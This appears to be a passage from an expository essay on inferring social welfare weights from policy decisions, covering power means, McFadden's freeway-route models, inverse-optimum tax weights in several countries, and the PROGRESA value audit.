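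In the task with pairwise choices, Pardeshi and colleagues set the true value of p to −1.62. The program recovered the weights better with more data and, surprisingly, with noisier choices. Its predictions improved with more data and less noise, but its estimates of p varied more than in the first task. They suggest this may be because changing p affects the error less when p is negative. When they repeated the task with p = 1.62, the estimates were more consistent. A model can therefore predict a decision-maker's choices well even when its estimate of her attitude to inequality is uncertain.

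The experiment shows that the program can recover a welfare function of the right form from realistic utilities. The researchers supplied both values of p, so the experiment doesn't reveal what the charity or any official cares about. The first value is an odd choice for a welfare function, since it lies outside the range that the Pigou–Dalton principle allows. With equal weights, it makes (9, 1) as good as giving both people about 7, so it would rank (9, 1) above (6, 6), even though (6, 6) is more equal and has a higher total. The second value makes (9, 1) only as good as giving both people about 1.5.

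### When the utilities are estimates

The method takes everybody's utilities as given. Pardeshi and colleagues acknowledge that real estimates contain errors and leave the problem to future work. Even a small error can make a consistent official look inconsistent. Suppose the official faced (9, 1) and (4, 4), as before, but a researcher wrongly recorded the first policy as (9, 2). Her choice of (4, 4) would now imply that p is below about −0.2. Her other choice still implies that p is above 0, so no equal-weight power mean fits both choices.

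The utilities must also be on a common scale with a meaningful zero, so that one person can be described as twice as well off as another. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) lists which power means remain usable under weaker assumptions. If researchers can compare the size of people's gains but not how well off they are, they can use only the utilitarian sum. If they can compare only who is better off, they must use the utility of the worst-off or the best-off person. Moving the zero changes the estimate of p. For example, adding 1 to every utility in the choice between (9, 1) and (4, 4) lowers the indifference point from 0.5 to about 0.35. Life satisfaction scores have this problem because it is uncertain whether a life about as good as being dead scores 1 or 2.

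*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out another difficulty with learning utilities from pairwise choices, as researchers did with the WeBuildAI data. Populations whose preferences differ fundamentally in terms of welfare can produce identical comparisons. Under the stronger assumption that each voter's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features, *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) proves that one question per voter is enough to estimate average welfare if enough voters take part. Accounting for inequality also requires estimating how much utilities vary between voters.

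### When no power mean fits

Some reasonable decision-makers don't use a power mean. For example, an official might first make sure that everybody has a utility of at least 2 and then maximise the total. She would choose (4, 4) over (16, 1), which implies that p is below 0, and (17, 2) over (9, 9), which implies that p is above about 0.86. A program that assumes a power mean would treat some of her choices as mistakes and might estimate a p that describes neither part of her rule. Her rule violates the axiom of common scale, because doubling every utility would raise the person at 1 to the minimum and reverse her first choice.

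*Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) drops the same axiom for another reason. It proposes welfare functions in which inequality matters more, or less, as the stakes rise. For example, an official might choose (9, 1) over (4, 4) when the units are extra days of life, but (4, 4) when they are extra years. The ratios don't change with the units, so a power mean has to give the same ranking in both cases.

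Researchers could instead assume only that a higher utility never makes a policy worse. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) make this assumption in a related problem, where evaluators combine scores on several criteria into an overall rating. They prove that fitting a linear model to more complex preferences can be about as bad as guessing, and can reverse which of two criteria seems more important. Their method balances how well a function fits the data against how far it departs from a linear model. On hotel ratings, it reduced the error in estimating the underlying function by up to 69 per cent compared with linear regression, but this improvement was modest compared with the noise in the ratings.

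A more flexible model needs more data, sometimes far more. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) proves that the information needed to find the best option for even two people can grow exponentially with the number of objectives if their utilities can be any function that never falls as an objective improves. It therefore assumes linear utilities. The power mean also gives up some flexibility to reduce the data needed. A researcher can check it by comparing its predictions on held-out decisions with those of a more flexible model.

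### Estimates from the public

Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, estimated the same kind of function from a representative sample of 2,068 British adults. Respondents rated how valuable it would be to raise a person's life satisfaction by one point from different starting levels, rather than choosing between policies. A rise from 2 to 3 was fixed at 100, and the median rating for a rise from 9 to 10 was 49. The resulting function is roughly an equal-weight power mean with p = 0.52, so someone with this function would be almost indifferent between (9, 1) and (4, 4).

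Many respondents found the task confusing. The 21 per cent for whom the questions made no sense at all gave answers equivalent to a p of about 1.1, which slightly favours the better off. Among those for whom the questions made complete sense, p was about 0.39.

The form of the question made an even larger difference. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) used gambles between levels of life satisfaction and found that 87 per cent of participants were averse to inequality in society. Layard and Oparina compare the two studies by setting the value of moving somebody from 2 to 4 at 100. Moving somebody from 8 to 10 is then worth more than 50 in their own survey, but only between about 2 and 13 in the gambles, depending on how they combine the answers. A power mean would need a p between roughly −0.8 and −2.3 to match the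 gambles. Researchers who estimate p from an official's choices must therefore decide which of these surveys to believe before they can tell whether the official shares the public's attitude to inequality.

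## Inferring a government's weights from its past decisions

Layard and Oparina's respondents put values on hypothetical gains. Since the 1970s, economists have also tried to estimate a government's priorities from its past decisions, often about roads and income taxes. Roads are easier to study because a highway department repeatedly chooses between a few routes, and a researcher can fit a choice model to those decisions. A country has only one income tax at a time, so economists assume that the government already has the tax it considers best, and work out what priorities would make that tax the best one possible.

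### Freeway routes in California

McFadden (1975), in *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy*, set out a method for inferring an organisation's priorities from the outcomes of its decisions. McFadden (1976) applied it to the California Division of Highways in a companion paper with the same main title. According to the economics website Econlib, the work began in 1965, when one of his graduate students at Berkeley asked for help with thesis data on where the state had put its freeways. At the time, economists had good statistical tools for things people buy in varying amounts, such as sugar, but not for choices between separate options.

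For each freeway, the researcher lists the alternative routes and measures their attributes. *Multi-agent Economics and the Emergence of Critical Markets* (2018) describes McFadden's example, in which the attributes included construction cost, length and parkland, and the fitted weights reflected the "tastes" of the decision-makers. The basic choice model extends easily to several routes. If S₁ is the weighted sum of the first route's attributes, the probability of choosing that route is

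P(route 1) = exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂) + exp(S₃) + …)

In an invented example, the best-fitting weights are −0.2 for each million dollars of construction cost and −0.1 for each acre of parkland. One route costs $40 million and takes 20 acres of park, another costs $45 million and takes 4 acres, and a third costs $50 million and takes none. Their scores are −10, −9.4 and −10, so the department would choose the second route 48 per cent of the time and each of the others 26 per cent. The ratio of the two weights implies that the department acts as if an acre of park were worth $500,000, and an auditor could compare this figure with the one in the department's manual.

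McFadden claimed only that an organisation behaves as if it followed the fitted rule. The weight on parkland would be the same whether officials valued parks or feared lawsuits.

McFadden examined what form of cost–benefit calculation the Division used, how it implicitly valued indirect benefits and costs, and whether political factors influenced its choice of routes. A researcher can test for political influence by adding a political fact about each route to a choice model that already includes costs and benefits, then checking whether it helps to predict the choices. The routes' benefit–cost ratios explained some, but not all, of the Division's decisions.

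### Planners and politicians

Later researchers compared the implied values with official ones. Eliasson and Lundberg (2010), in *Do cost-benefit analyses influence transport investment decisions?*, found that planners used cost–benefit analysis, but their selections implied a higher value for freight benefits and a lower value for traffic safety than the official guidelines recommended.

In other cases costs and benefits hardly seem to matter. Fridstrom and Elvik (1997), in *The Barely Revealed Preference behind Road Investment Priorities*, studied how regional officials in Norway ranked competing road projects. They treated each ranking as a series of choices, in which officials picked the top project from the whole list, then the next from those that remained, and so on. Costs and benefits had statistically significant effects on the rankings but were of only marginal importance.

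If decision-makers give little weight to cost, the method's price estimates for everything else are also imprecise. Suppose the weight on parkland is −0.1 as before and the estimated weight on cost is only −0.01, but −0.03 or −0.001 would fit the data almost as well. The implied price of an acre is then $10 million, but it could also be about $3 million or $100 million.

Different parts of one government may also have different priorities. Eliasson, Börjesson and colleagues (2015), in *Does Benefit-Cost Efficiency Influence Transport Investment Decisions?*, found that benefit–cost ratios strongly affected Swedish civil servants' decisions, especially on expensive projects. The ratios affected Swedish politicians' decisions only weakly, and only on small projects. In Norway, neither benefits nor costs seemed to affect which projects went ahead. Governments in both countries tended to favour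 regions where they had strong electoral support.

### From a tax schedule to welfare weights

Economists use the inverse-optimum method to solve for the welfare weights that would make the existing income tax schedule optimal. The weight g(y) measures how much the government values giving another euro to someone who earns y, compared with keeping that euro in the treasury.

Isaak and Jessen (2023), in *A Simulation Method to Calculate Inverse-Optimum Social Marginal Welfare Weights*, give a simple version of the derivation:

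1. The government cuts the tax of everyone who earns about y by one euro.
2. If nobody changed their behaviour, this would cost the government exactly one euro per person.
3. Some people do change how much they earn. Somebody who earns a little more than y may drop a few hours to get the tax cut, and somebody without a job may take one that pays y. These moves change what the government collects in tax and pays out in benefits. The net loss of revenue from them, per euro of tax cut, is the fiscal externality, FE. It is negative if the moves bring in money.
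4. The people who move gain almost nothing from moving. They were already earning the amount that suited them best, and a small step away from the best choice makes very little difference. (This is the envelope theorem.) The benefit of the tax cut is therefore just the euro that each person receives, which the government values at g(y).
5. If g(y) were larger than the cost, the government could do better by making the tax cut. If it were smaller, the government could do better by raising the tax instead. At the optimum neither change helps, so the two must be equal:

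g(y) = 1 + FE(y)

If taxes had no effect on behaviour, every weight would equal 1, even for a government that cared a great deal about the poor. Redistribution would not reduce total income, so such a government would keep redistributing until it valued an extra euro equally in anyone's hands. The weights reflect how much a government values an extra euro for each person after the redistribution it has already done, so they don't measure its general attitude to poverty.

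### The United States and Germany

*Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights* (Hendren, 2020) estimated the weights for the United States from every income tax return for 2012 and existing estimates of how people respond to taxes. Giving low earners another dollar through the earned income tax credit, a benefit for people in work, costs the government about $1.15, because some people adjust their earnings to get a larger credit. Giving people with high incomes a dollar by lowering their tax rates costs only about $0.65, because the lower rates lead them to earn more, and they pay tax on the extra income. If the tax system is optimal, these costs imply that a dollar to the poor counts about 1.77 times as much as a dollar to the rich.

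Hendren shows that the weights are generally above 1 for incomes below about $43,000 and below 1 for higher incomes. This pattern holds however strongly people respond to taxes, but the exact figures depend on the strength of that response.

These weights are useful even to someone who doubts that Congress was optimising, because they also show what it costs to move money between rich and poor through the tax system. If a policy gives poor people $1 and costs rich people $1.50, an unweighted cost–benefit analysis would reject it. But if the government then took the dollar back from the poor through the tax system, it would save $1.15, which would pay for a tax cut worth $1.77 to the rich. That would leave the poor where they started and the rich 27 cents better off. Hendren argues that analysts should use the weights to measure economic efficiency in this way, because it doesn't require them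 to judge how much the poor deserve.

The weights are harder to interpret as statements of priority, because they combine how much an extra dollar adds to a person's welfare with how much the government values that welfare. Suppose welfare depends on the logarithm of income, as in the Treasury's life-satisfaction regressions. An extra dollar then adds ten times as much welfare to somebody with a tenth of the income. If a government's tax system implies that it values this dollar only 1.77 times as much, it favours the poorer person in money terms but counts a unit of their welfare at less than a fifth of a unit of the richer person's.

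Isaak and Jessen estimated the weights for Germany in 2017 from a survey of 12,911 households. They simulated giving €100 a year to each percentile of the income distribution in turn and predicted how many hours people would work. The implied weight was almost 2.9 for the poorest percentile, about 2 at the 10th and just below 1 at the 20th. It rose slightly between the 25th and the 35th, then fell again.

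The dip reflects a common finding that governments seem to put low weights on the working poor. Topping up low wages draws people into work, which recovers part of the cost. Because this makes the group cheap to help, a government that valued it as highly as the groups just below and above it in income would already have helped it more. This inference assumes the government knows how cheap the help is.

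### How an assumption about behaviour can change the sign

For people with very high incomes, the calculation reduces to one line:

g = 1 − e·a·T / (1 − T)

Here T is the marginal tax rate, the share of the last euro earned that is paid in tax. The elasticity of taxable income, e, is the percentage by which people's taxable income rises when the share they keep, 1 − T, rises by 1 per cent. The Pareto parameter, a, describes how quickly the number of people falls as income rises. If a is 1.5, the average income of everyone above any high threshold is three times the threshold. If a is larger, the average is closer to the threshold.

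Suppose a top tax rate of 50 per cent applies to income above €100,000, and a is 1.5, so people above the threshold earn €300,000 on average. The government cuts the rate to 49 per cent. An average top earner pays this rate on €200,000, so the cut saves her €2,000. The share she keeps of her income above the threshold rises from 50 to 51 per cent, an increase of 2 per cent.

If e is 0.3, her income rises by 0.6 per cent, or €1,800, and the government collects about half of this in tax. The cut therefore costs the government about €1,100 for every €2,000 it gives away, and the weight on top earners is 0.55. If e is 0.7, her income rises by €4,200 and the government collects about €2,100 of it, which is more than the €2,000 it gave away, so the weight is −0.05.

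The tax rate and the distribution of income are the same in both calculations. At an elasticity of about 0.67 the weight is zero, so the government is setting the tax rate that raises the most money from the rich and doesn't otherwise care what happens to them. Above 0.67, it could collect more by taxing them less, and if it knew this and kept the higher rate, it would be giving up revenue to make rich people poorer.

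### Negative weights in France and Sweden

Bourguignon and Spadaro (2008), in *Tax-Benefit Revealed Social Preferences*, found negative weights of this kind in France. They used a 1995 household survey and began with single workers who got at least 90 per cent of their income from work. When they counted only income tax, similar levies and non-contributory benefits, the marginal tax rate rose from 18 per cent for the lowest-paid to 36 per cent for the highest-paid. The weights inferred from these rates were positive and fell steadily as wages rose, with a labour supply elasticity of either 0.1 or 0.5.

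They then added health insurance contributions. French workers pay these roughly in proportion to their wages but receive much the same cover, so the contributions redistribute income as a tax does. Including the contributions raised marginal rates by about 15 percentage points. Every weight was still positive with an elasticity of 0.1, but with 0.5 the weights on the best-paid 5 per cent were negative.

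Bourguignon and Spadaro conclude that the French authorities either believed people would respond weakly to taxes or were not "Paretian", meaning they counted a gain to some people as a loss to society. The weights on the rich turn negative at an elasticity of about 0.35 if health insurance contributions are counted as a tax, and about 0.75 if they are not. Earlier French studies had found elasticities of 0.1 to 0.2 for men and about 0.5 on average for married women, so 0.5 may be too high for single workers. The evidence that the French government was hostile to the rich is therefore weak, because it depends on both assuming a strong response to taxes and counting health insurance contributions as a tax.

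The Swedish case is stronger. Bastani and Lundberg (2017), in *Political preferences for redistribution in Sweden*, used administrative records to estimate the weights for 1971 to 2012. Assuming an elasticity of 0.2, the weight on the top tenth of earners was negative throughout, especially in the 1970s and 1980s. Bastani and Lundberg also examined what elasticity Swedish politicians believed in, since, as the economists Benjamin Lockwood and Matthew Weinzierl have stressed, a policymaker's values can only be inferred from the trade-offs she thought she faced. Government reports suggested that they believed it was not far from 0.2.

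The elasticity at which the weight on top earners would have been zero ranged from 0.03 to 0.16 over the period. Under the formula for top incomes, an elasticity of 0.2 implies a weight of −0.25 when the break-even value is 0.16, and about −5.7 when it is 0.03. The first weight is close enough to zero that a small error in the politicians' beliefs could explain it, and Bastani and Lundberg find positive weights for the later years when they assume a lower elasticity. The second is much harder to explain this way, but it is also hard to believe that any government would give up 5.7 kronor of revenue to take one krona from a top earner, as a weight of −5.7 implies. It seems more likely that the politicians weren't thinking about the revenue effects of top tax rates at all, or that they had reasons for high rates that the model leaves out.

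Elsewhere in the Swedish income distribution, the weights were high for people without work, low for people in low-paid work, and high again around the middle. The weight on non-workers rose sharply in the 1970s, fell substantially around the tax reforms of the late 1980s and early 1990s, and has risen steadily since. These changes are probably more reliable than the level in any one year, because a wrong elasticity would usually push every year's estimate in the same direction.

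### Four Dutch parties

A national tax is the work of many governments, so the weights inferred from it can't be attributed to any one of them. *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties* (Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman, 2017) avoids part of this problem by using election programmes. Since 1986, the main Dutch parties have voluntarily given their detailed tax and spending plans to the CPB, a government economics bureau that parties and the press regard as non-partisan. The CPB publishes the plans' likely effects before each election. The plans also matter after the election, since 92 per cent of the measures in the coalition agreement for 2012 to 2017 had appeared in the parties' programmes.

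Jacobs and colleagues took the plans of four parties for the 2002 election and calculated the weights that would make each plan optimal. From left to right, the parties were the SP (socialist), the PvdA (labour), the CDA (Christian democratic) and the VVD (conservative-liberal). They could then compare the inferred weights with the parties' known positions:

- All four gave more weight to the poor than to the rich. The left-wing parties gave more to the poor and less to the rich than the right-wing parties did.
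- All four gave more weight to people on middle incomes than to the poor.
- The weights on the richest were close to zero, and slightly negative in the main calculation.
- The differences between the parties were small, and all four sets of weights were close to those implied by the existing tax system.

The order of the parties is some evidence that the method measures real political differences, because the calculation uses the parties' tax plans and not their labels. Differences in beliefs about behaviour are less of a problem here than in the studies of whole countries, because Dutch politicians largely accept the CPB's estimates. When Jacobs and colleagues varied the elasticities, the higher weight on middle incomes remained, but the negative weight at the top disappeared if they assumed that top earners respond less to taxes.

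The small differences are more surprising, given how the parties talk about each other. The VVD's leader, Mark Rutte, accused the left of destroying wealth, and the SP accused the right of making "the rich richer and the poor poorer". Jacobs and colleagues attribute the small differences to political constraints. A party needs votes from the middle, has to negotiate with coalition partners, and faces resistance from anyone who benefits from the current system. They call their estimates "political weights" instead of welfare weights because the estimates reflect what a party thinks it can win with as well as whom it wants to help.

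The method also probably makes the parties look more alike than they are. It treats each plan as the party's ideal tax system, but a party's four-year programme usually changes only a few things in the existing system. If the SP wanted to double the benefits of the poorest and proposed a 5 per cent rise as a first step, its inferred weights would hardly differ from the VVD's. The direction in which each party would change the existing weights may be a better guide to its values than the weights themselves.

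### Which taxes can be rationalised

Economists can find weights for many real tax systems, but this may offer little reassurance, because such weights exist under mild conditions. *A general theory of inverse welfare functions* (Bergstrom and Dodds, 2026) proves this result. The main condition is that total tax revenue responds smoothly to small changes in the tax. Roughly, halving a small change must halve its effect on revenue, and the combined effect of several small changes must equal the sum of their separate effects. Revenue can meet this condition even if the marginal tax rate jumps at certain incomes, people bunch just below those incomes, and some people stop working.

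Their formula is a more general form of the one above:

weight on a person's welfare = revenue effect of a tax change at that person's choices / value of another euro to people who make those choices

Dividing the weight on a person's money by the welfare they would gain from another euro gives the weight on their welfare. Almost any smooth enough tax has such weights, so finding them doesn't show that a government was maximising anything. An economist could usually calculate them even if a parliament had chosen its tax rates at random.

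The signs of the weights are more informative. Bergstrom and Dodds prove that if every weight is positive, the tax is Pareto efficient, meaning that no reform can make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. If some weights are negative, such a reform exists. In the example with an elasticity of 0.7, cutting the top rate gives each top earner €2,000 and leaves the government with €100 more, which it can share among everybody else. A critic who has the right elasticity can recommend this reform without knowing what the government valued.

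However, the weights show only that small changes to the tax would not help. A very different tax might still do better by the same weights, and proving that no other tax would do better is much harder.

The weights also depend on what the economist includes in the model. Bergstrom and Dodds calculated them for a smoothed version of the US income tax and then made the model more realistic in five ways, one at a time. For example, they let taxes affect wages, added a property tax, and allowed people to dislike inequality itself. These changes could alter the weights substantially and could also change the conclusions about whether the tax was efficient and which reforms would improve it.

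Sometimes no set of weights can explain a government's decisions, typically when people make more kinds of choices than there are ways in which they differ. Suppose people differ only in how much they can earn, but the government taxes both earnings and savings. It could change how the tax varies with savings while leaving everyone's bill the same at their present choices. By the envelope theorem, nobody would be noticeably better or worse off, but people would save different amounts and revenue would change. If such a reform raises revenue, no set of weights can make the existing tax optimal, because the weights apply only to people's gains and losses, and the reform causes almost none.

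Bergstrom and Dodds show that, in a standard model of this kind, often no weights can justify a tax on savings or on particular goods, even if the government wanted to make some people as miserable as possible. Governments do tax both. If an economist finds no weights that justify such a tax, the policy may be wasteful, or the economist may have assumed that people are more alike than they are.

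## Separating who benefits most from who is favoured

An income tax depends on one characteristic, income, and changes one outcome, the money people have left. Many other programmes rank people by a dozen characteristics and affect their health, schooling and spending. Björkegren and colleagues extend the inverse-optimum method to these programmes. They estimate how much each household gains, then search for the welfare and impact weights that best reconcile those gains with the programme's ranking.

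One test of the method used PROGRESA, the Mexican cash-transfer programme, whose poverty score ranked indigenous households well above otherwise similar ones. Indigenous households also gained more from the money, which could help explain a ranking that, as VoxDev notes, a critic might call ethnic favouritism.

### Estimating each household's gain

PROGRESA began in 1997 and paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month, about $20 at the time. Families had to send their children to school or attend regular doctor's visits, and about 99 per cent of them complied. Administrators randomly picked 320 of the 506 villages in the evaluation to start in summer 1998, while the other 186 waited until 2000. Because the order was random, differences between the two groups in November 1999 measure the programme's effects. On average, it raised consumption per person by 0.149 in logarithms, or about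 16 per cent, and cut sick days by 0.165 a month per young child, but it hardly changed school absences.

The method needs a gain for each household, not just an average. Nobody can observe the same household both with and without the transfer, so Björkegren and colleagues predict its gain from its characteristics, using a regression of the form

outcome = c + d·x + T × (e + f·x)

Here x is the list of a household's characteristics, including income, whether the head is indigenous, and detailed counts of members by age and sex. T is 1 in villages that started early and 0 in the others. The computer estimates c, d, e and f, and the household's predicted gain is e + f·x. Most of the predicted changes in log consumption lie between −0.1 and 0.4.

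*(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (Blumenstock, Björkegren and Knight, 2022), an earlier version of the same study, reports a regression in which log consumption rose by 0.146 more in indigenous households than in others. Its main results instead use a causal forest, a machine-learning method for finding groups of households with different treatment effects without assuming that the effects are linear.

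The later version estimates the gains using data on 6,784 eligible households and extends the predictions to ineligible ones. It ranks 7,767 households, each with at least one child aged 5 or under and one aged 6 to 16. Nearly all qualified for almost the same payment, so the researchers treat every household as costing the same to help.

### From gains to weights

The second step assigns each household a value:

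V = w × (b₁ × change in log consumption + b₂ × change in school days missed + b₃ × change in sick days + a)

The welfare weight, w, depends on five characteristics: the household's income and size, and the head's age, education and indigenous status. In the 2022 version, these were the five that Mexican residents most often said the government should consider. Each characteristic multiplies w by its own factor, so the weight for an indigenous household of six includes one factor for indigenous status and another for size. The impact weights b₁, b₂ and b₃ are the same for everyone. The researchers fix the scale by setting the constant a, the value of the transfer apart from its measured effects, to 1.

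The ranking is treated like the Norwegian road priorities, as a series of choices. At each place on the list,

P(this household comes next) = exp(V) / (sum of exp(V) for this household and all those below it)

Suppose three households have values of 2, 1 and 0. The first has a 67 per cent chance of ranking first, and the second then has a 73 per cent chance of ranking above the third, so the probability of the whole order is 49 per cent. The reverse order has a probability of 2 per cent. With 7,767 households, the probability of any particular order is tiny, but maximum likelihood can still find the best-fitting weights.

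Björkegren and colleagues calculate margins of error by repeating both steps many times, each time randomly varying how much each household's data counts. The margins of error therefore include uncertainty about the gains as well as the weights.

### The exclusion restriction

Suppose every indigenous household gains 2 units, every other household gains 1, and officials rank indigenous households first. They might be ranking households by their gains, or they might favour indigenous households regardless of the gains. More data of the same kind would never show which, because the households that gain more are always the indigenous ones.

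Now suppose that, within each group, households with more women aged 20 to 34 gain more, and that officials don't care about the number of young women in itself. If these households also rank higher within each group, gains must affect the ranking. A researcher can estimate the size of that effect, use it to work out how much of the indigenous households' lead comes from their larger gains, and attribute the rest to welfare weights.

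The exclusion restriction requires that some characteristics predict how much a household benefits without affecting how much its welfare counts. Without it, the impact weights could all be zero and the model would fit just as well, because the welfare weights could account for the whole ranking. For PROGRESA, Björkegren and colleagues leave the detailed counts of household members by age and sex out of the welfare weights. They think it unlikely that the programme valued a child's welfare differently because of how many men or women lived in the house. The 2022 version also left these counts out but didn't state the restriction.

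The method also requires gains to differ across households, because if everyone gained the same amount, it would only describe who ranks higher. Nor can households' consumption and health gains always be proportional to each other, because then no one could tell which of the two mattered to the ranking.

Björkegren and colleagues give an example of how the restriction can fail. An official wants to reach the neediest households and doesn't care what they do with the money, but these households happen to spend more of it on food. If a researcher leaves the signs of neediness out of the welfare weights, the researcher will wrongly conclude that the official values everyone equally and wants people to eat more.

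Household composition could cause this problem in PROGRESA. The poverty score used household structure to identify the poor, so a particular mix of ages may have raised a household's rank because it was a sign of need. If such households also increased their consumption more than others, part of the estimated weight on consumption reflects need instead. Björkegren and colleagues report that almost all their results stay qualitatively the same when they change which characteristics enter the welfare weights. This reduces the concern but can't rule out a kind of need that none of their variables measures.

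A researcher who doubts the restriction can still fix some of the weights and estimate the others, though her estimates will depend on the values she fixed. For example, she could assume equal welfare weights and find the impact weights that best fit the ranking, or take the value of a sick day from medical research and solve for the welfare weights.

### What the 1999 ranking implies

The first column of figures below describes the ranking without accounting for gains. The next two give the welfare weights implied by the original poverty score and by a score the government introduced in 2003. The last gives the median answers from a 2023 survey of Mexican residents.

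| Characteristic | 1999 ranking alone | 1999 implied weight | 2003 implied weight | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 0.606 | −0.174 | 0.062 | 0.065 |
| Log income | −0.237 | −0.190 | −0.072 | −0.071 |
| Each household member | 0.116 | 0.104 | 0.086 | 0.015 |
| Each year of the head's age | −0.020 | −0.016 | −0.001 | 0.004 |
| Head finished middle school | −1.007 | −0.727 | −0.416 | −0.065 |

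The figures are logarithms, so zero means a characteristic makes no difference. The estimate for indigenous households, −0.174 (95 per cent interval −0.225 to −0.042), corresponds to a welfare weight about 16 per cent lower than that of otherwise similar non-indigenous households. The 1999 ranking also implies 11 per cent more weight for each additional household member, 12 per cent less for a household with twice the income, and about half the weight if the head finished middle school. The higher weight for poorer households adds to the effect of using the logarithm of consumption, which already makes an extra peso count for more in a poorer household.

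A rough calculation shows how a group can rank higher and still have a lower weight. The estimated b₁ is 6.07. Take two households that differ only in that one is indigenous, and suppose their log consumption would rise by 0.24 and 0.09, a gap close to the one in the 2022 regression. Ignoring schooling and sickness, their benefits are

6.07 × 0.24 + 1 = 2.46 for the indigenous household
6.07 × 0.09 + 1 = 1.55 for the other

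With equal welfare weights, the indigenous household's value would be 59 per cent higher. In the actual ranking, indigenous households had a smaller lead than their gains alone would justify at this b₁, so the model assigns them a weight below 1. A weight of 0.84 reduces the lead to about 34 per cent.

The model explains only a small part of the order. If no two households tied, the published fit implies that each household was, on average, about 12 per cent more likely to take its actual place under the model than under a random shuffle. The poverty score was a fixed formula, so little of the remaining variation is random. Much of it probably comes from items that the score included and the model leaves out, such as housing materials.

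### Valuing outcomes differently from parents

The impact weights measure how much more, or less, an outcome counts in the ranking than it does for the household. Families choose how to use the cash, so by the envelope theorem, shifting a little of a family's money from savings to food makes almost no difference to its welfare as the family sees it. An official who shared the family's values would therefore care about the extra cash but give no additional credit for how the family used it. If the impact weights are all zero, the policy is non-paternalistic.

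The weight on log consumption is 6.07, with an interval from 4.04 to 7.19. Households whose consumption would rise more were ranked higher than they would have been by an official who deferred to them. VoxDev suggests that the designers may have worried that parents spent too little on their children, and so favoured households that would spend the transfer instead of saving it. The weight on a missed school day is −0.48, with an interval from −1.33 to −0.03 that only just excludes zero. The weight on a sick day is −0.05 and could easily be zero.

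On these estimates, about 55 per cent of the programme's value to households comes from simply providing the transfer, 45 per cent from its effect on consumption, and less than 1 per cent from health and schooling. The last share seems low for a programme whose documents emphasised the health and education of poor children as well as poverty, but school absences barely changed, so even a large weight on them would have added little.

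Björkegren and colleagues reject both equal welfare weights (p ≈ 4 × 10⁻³¹) and non-paternalism (p ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹³). A p-value is the probability of seeing evidence at least this strong against a hypothesis if the hypothesis were true. Both values are calculated on the assumption that the model is right. The official who cared only about need would also fail the test for non-paternalism, although she had no view on how families should use the money.

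### What the result for indigenous households depends on

The estimate of −0.174 depends heavily on b₁. If b₁ were 1 instead of 6.07, the two households in the calculation above would have benefits of 1.24 and 1.09. A lead of 34 per cent would then require a welfare weight about 17 per cent higher for the indigenous household. If all the impact weights were zero, as a non-paternalistic policy requires, the welfare weights would equal those estimated from the ranking alone, including 0.606 for indigenous households. So the claim that PROGRESA did not favour indigenous households holds only if its ranking gave weight to consumption gains for their own sake. The evidence for that comes from the exclusion restriction.

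Several of the researchers' own checks give a positive weight:

- When they measure consumption in pesos instead of logarithms, the indigenous weight is positive, though much smaller relative to the other weights than the ranking alone would suggest. If indigenous households started with less, their advantage would shrink when measured in pesos.
- When they use only whether each household was eligible, ignoring its exact rank, the weight is again positive and relatively small, and its interval nearly includes zero. A similar check in the 2022 version, which split households at the middle of the ranking, gave a negative weight with a margin of error too large to be informative.
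- When they assume that only one outcome matters and give it the same weight as the constant, the weight is positive but in most cases smaller than in the ranking alone.
- When they leave consumption out entirely, the results are close to the ranking alone.

The results change little when the analysis uses causal forests, counts food and other consumption separately, includes only eligible households in the second step, or corrects for noise in the predicted gains. On balance, the evidence supports the claim that larger gains explain much of the priority given to indigenous households, provided that consumption gains mattered to the ranking. It does not settle whether their welfare weight was higher or lower than that of other households.

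The two versions of the study describe this finding differently. Blumenstock and colleagues write in their abstract that indigenous households "were in fact assigned a lower welfare weight", which they estimated to be 11.7 per cent lower. In the abstract for the *Review of Economic Studies*, Björkegren and colleagues write only that the programme "did not actually assign them a higher welfare weight". The main estimate moved further below zero between the two versions, so the softer wording fits the checks better than it fits that estimate. Even this wording is too firm for the estimates in which the weight is positive.

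The experiment also cannot rule out differences in how households shared the money. Other research on PROGRESA found that recipients helped neighbours outside the programme, mostly through gifts and loans. If some groups shared more than others, the estimated gains miss part of the benefit of paying them. The weights apply only to families with children in poor villages, and they rest on the assumption that any outcome left out, such as long-term investment, either didn't change or didn't matter to the ranking.

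### Auditing the values of a policy

Björkegren and colleagues call this kind of analysis a "value audit". It produces a short table that lists the implied weights on people and outcomes and shows whether the policy is egalitarian and whether it is paternalistic. Auditors can do this without the policymaker's cooperation if they have a ranking or a list of recipients, an estimate of how much different people gain, and a defensible choice of which characteristics may affect welfare weights.

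An audit can compare two versions of a policy, such as the 1999 and 2003 poverty scores. The government had changed the score to give older and smaller households more priority. Under the 1999 score, a household whose head was 20 years older had about 27 per cent less weight, but under the 2003 score the difference was only about 2 per cent. The change also reduced the extra weight on poor households. Doubling a household's income lowered its weight by 12 per cent under the old score and 5 per cent under the new one. The implied weight on indigenous households became slightly positive, with an interval from 0.005 to 0.196.

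The researchers surveyed 429 Mexican residents in 2023 to compare these weights with what the public wanted. They used price lists, in which a respondent repeatedly chooses between giving money to one household and giving a different amount to another. The point at which the respondent switches from one household to the other reveals the weight. For example, someone who thinks 100 pesos for an indigenous household is as good as 107 pesos for a similar non-indigenous one gives the indigenous household a weight of 1.07, or about 0.065 in logarithms, which was the median in 2023.

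Residents therefore favoured indigenous households slightly, whereas the main estimate for the 1999 score has the opposite sign. The signs agree on income, household size and education. The sizes of the weights differ a great deal, although Björkegren and colleagues describe the two sets as similar. Residents gave a household about 6 per cent less weight if its head had finished middle school, compared with about 52 per cent less under the 1999 score. Given the margins of error, residents' weights on income and household size could be zero. In most respects, their answers were closer to equal treatment than the programme was.

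The evidence for a disagreement about indigenous households is also weaker than one survey suggests. In an earlier survey, in 2021, Blumenstock and colleagues recruited 315 residents through an online panel and estimated a median weight of about −0.06. The standard error was about as large, so the true figure could have been positive. From that survey alone, an auditor would have found no clear conflict between the public and the programme. Respondents in both surveys were also judging a policy more than 20 years after it began.

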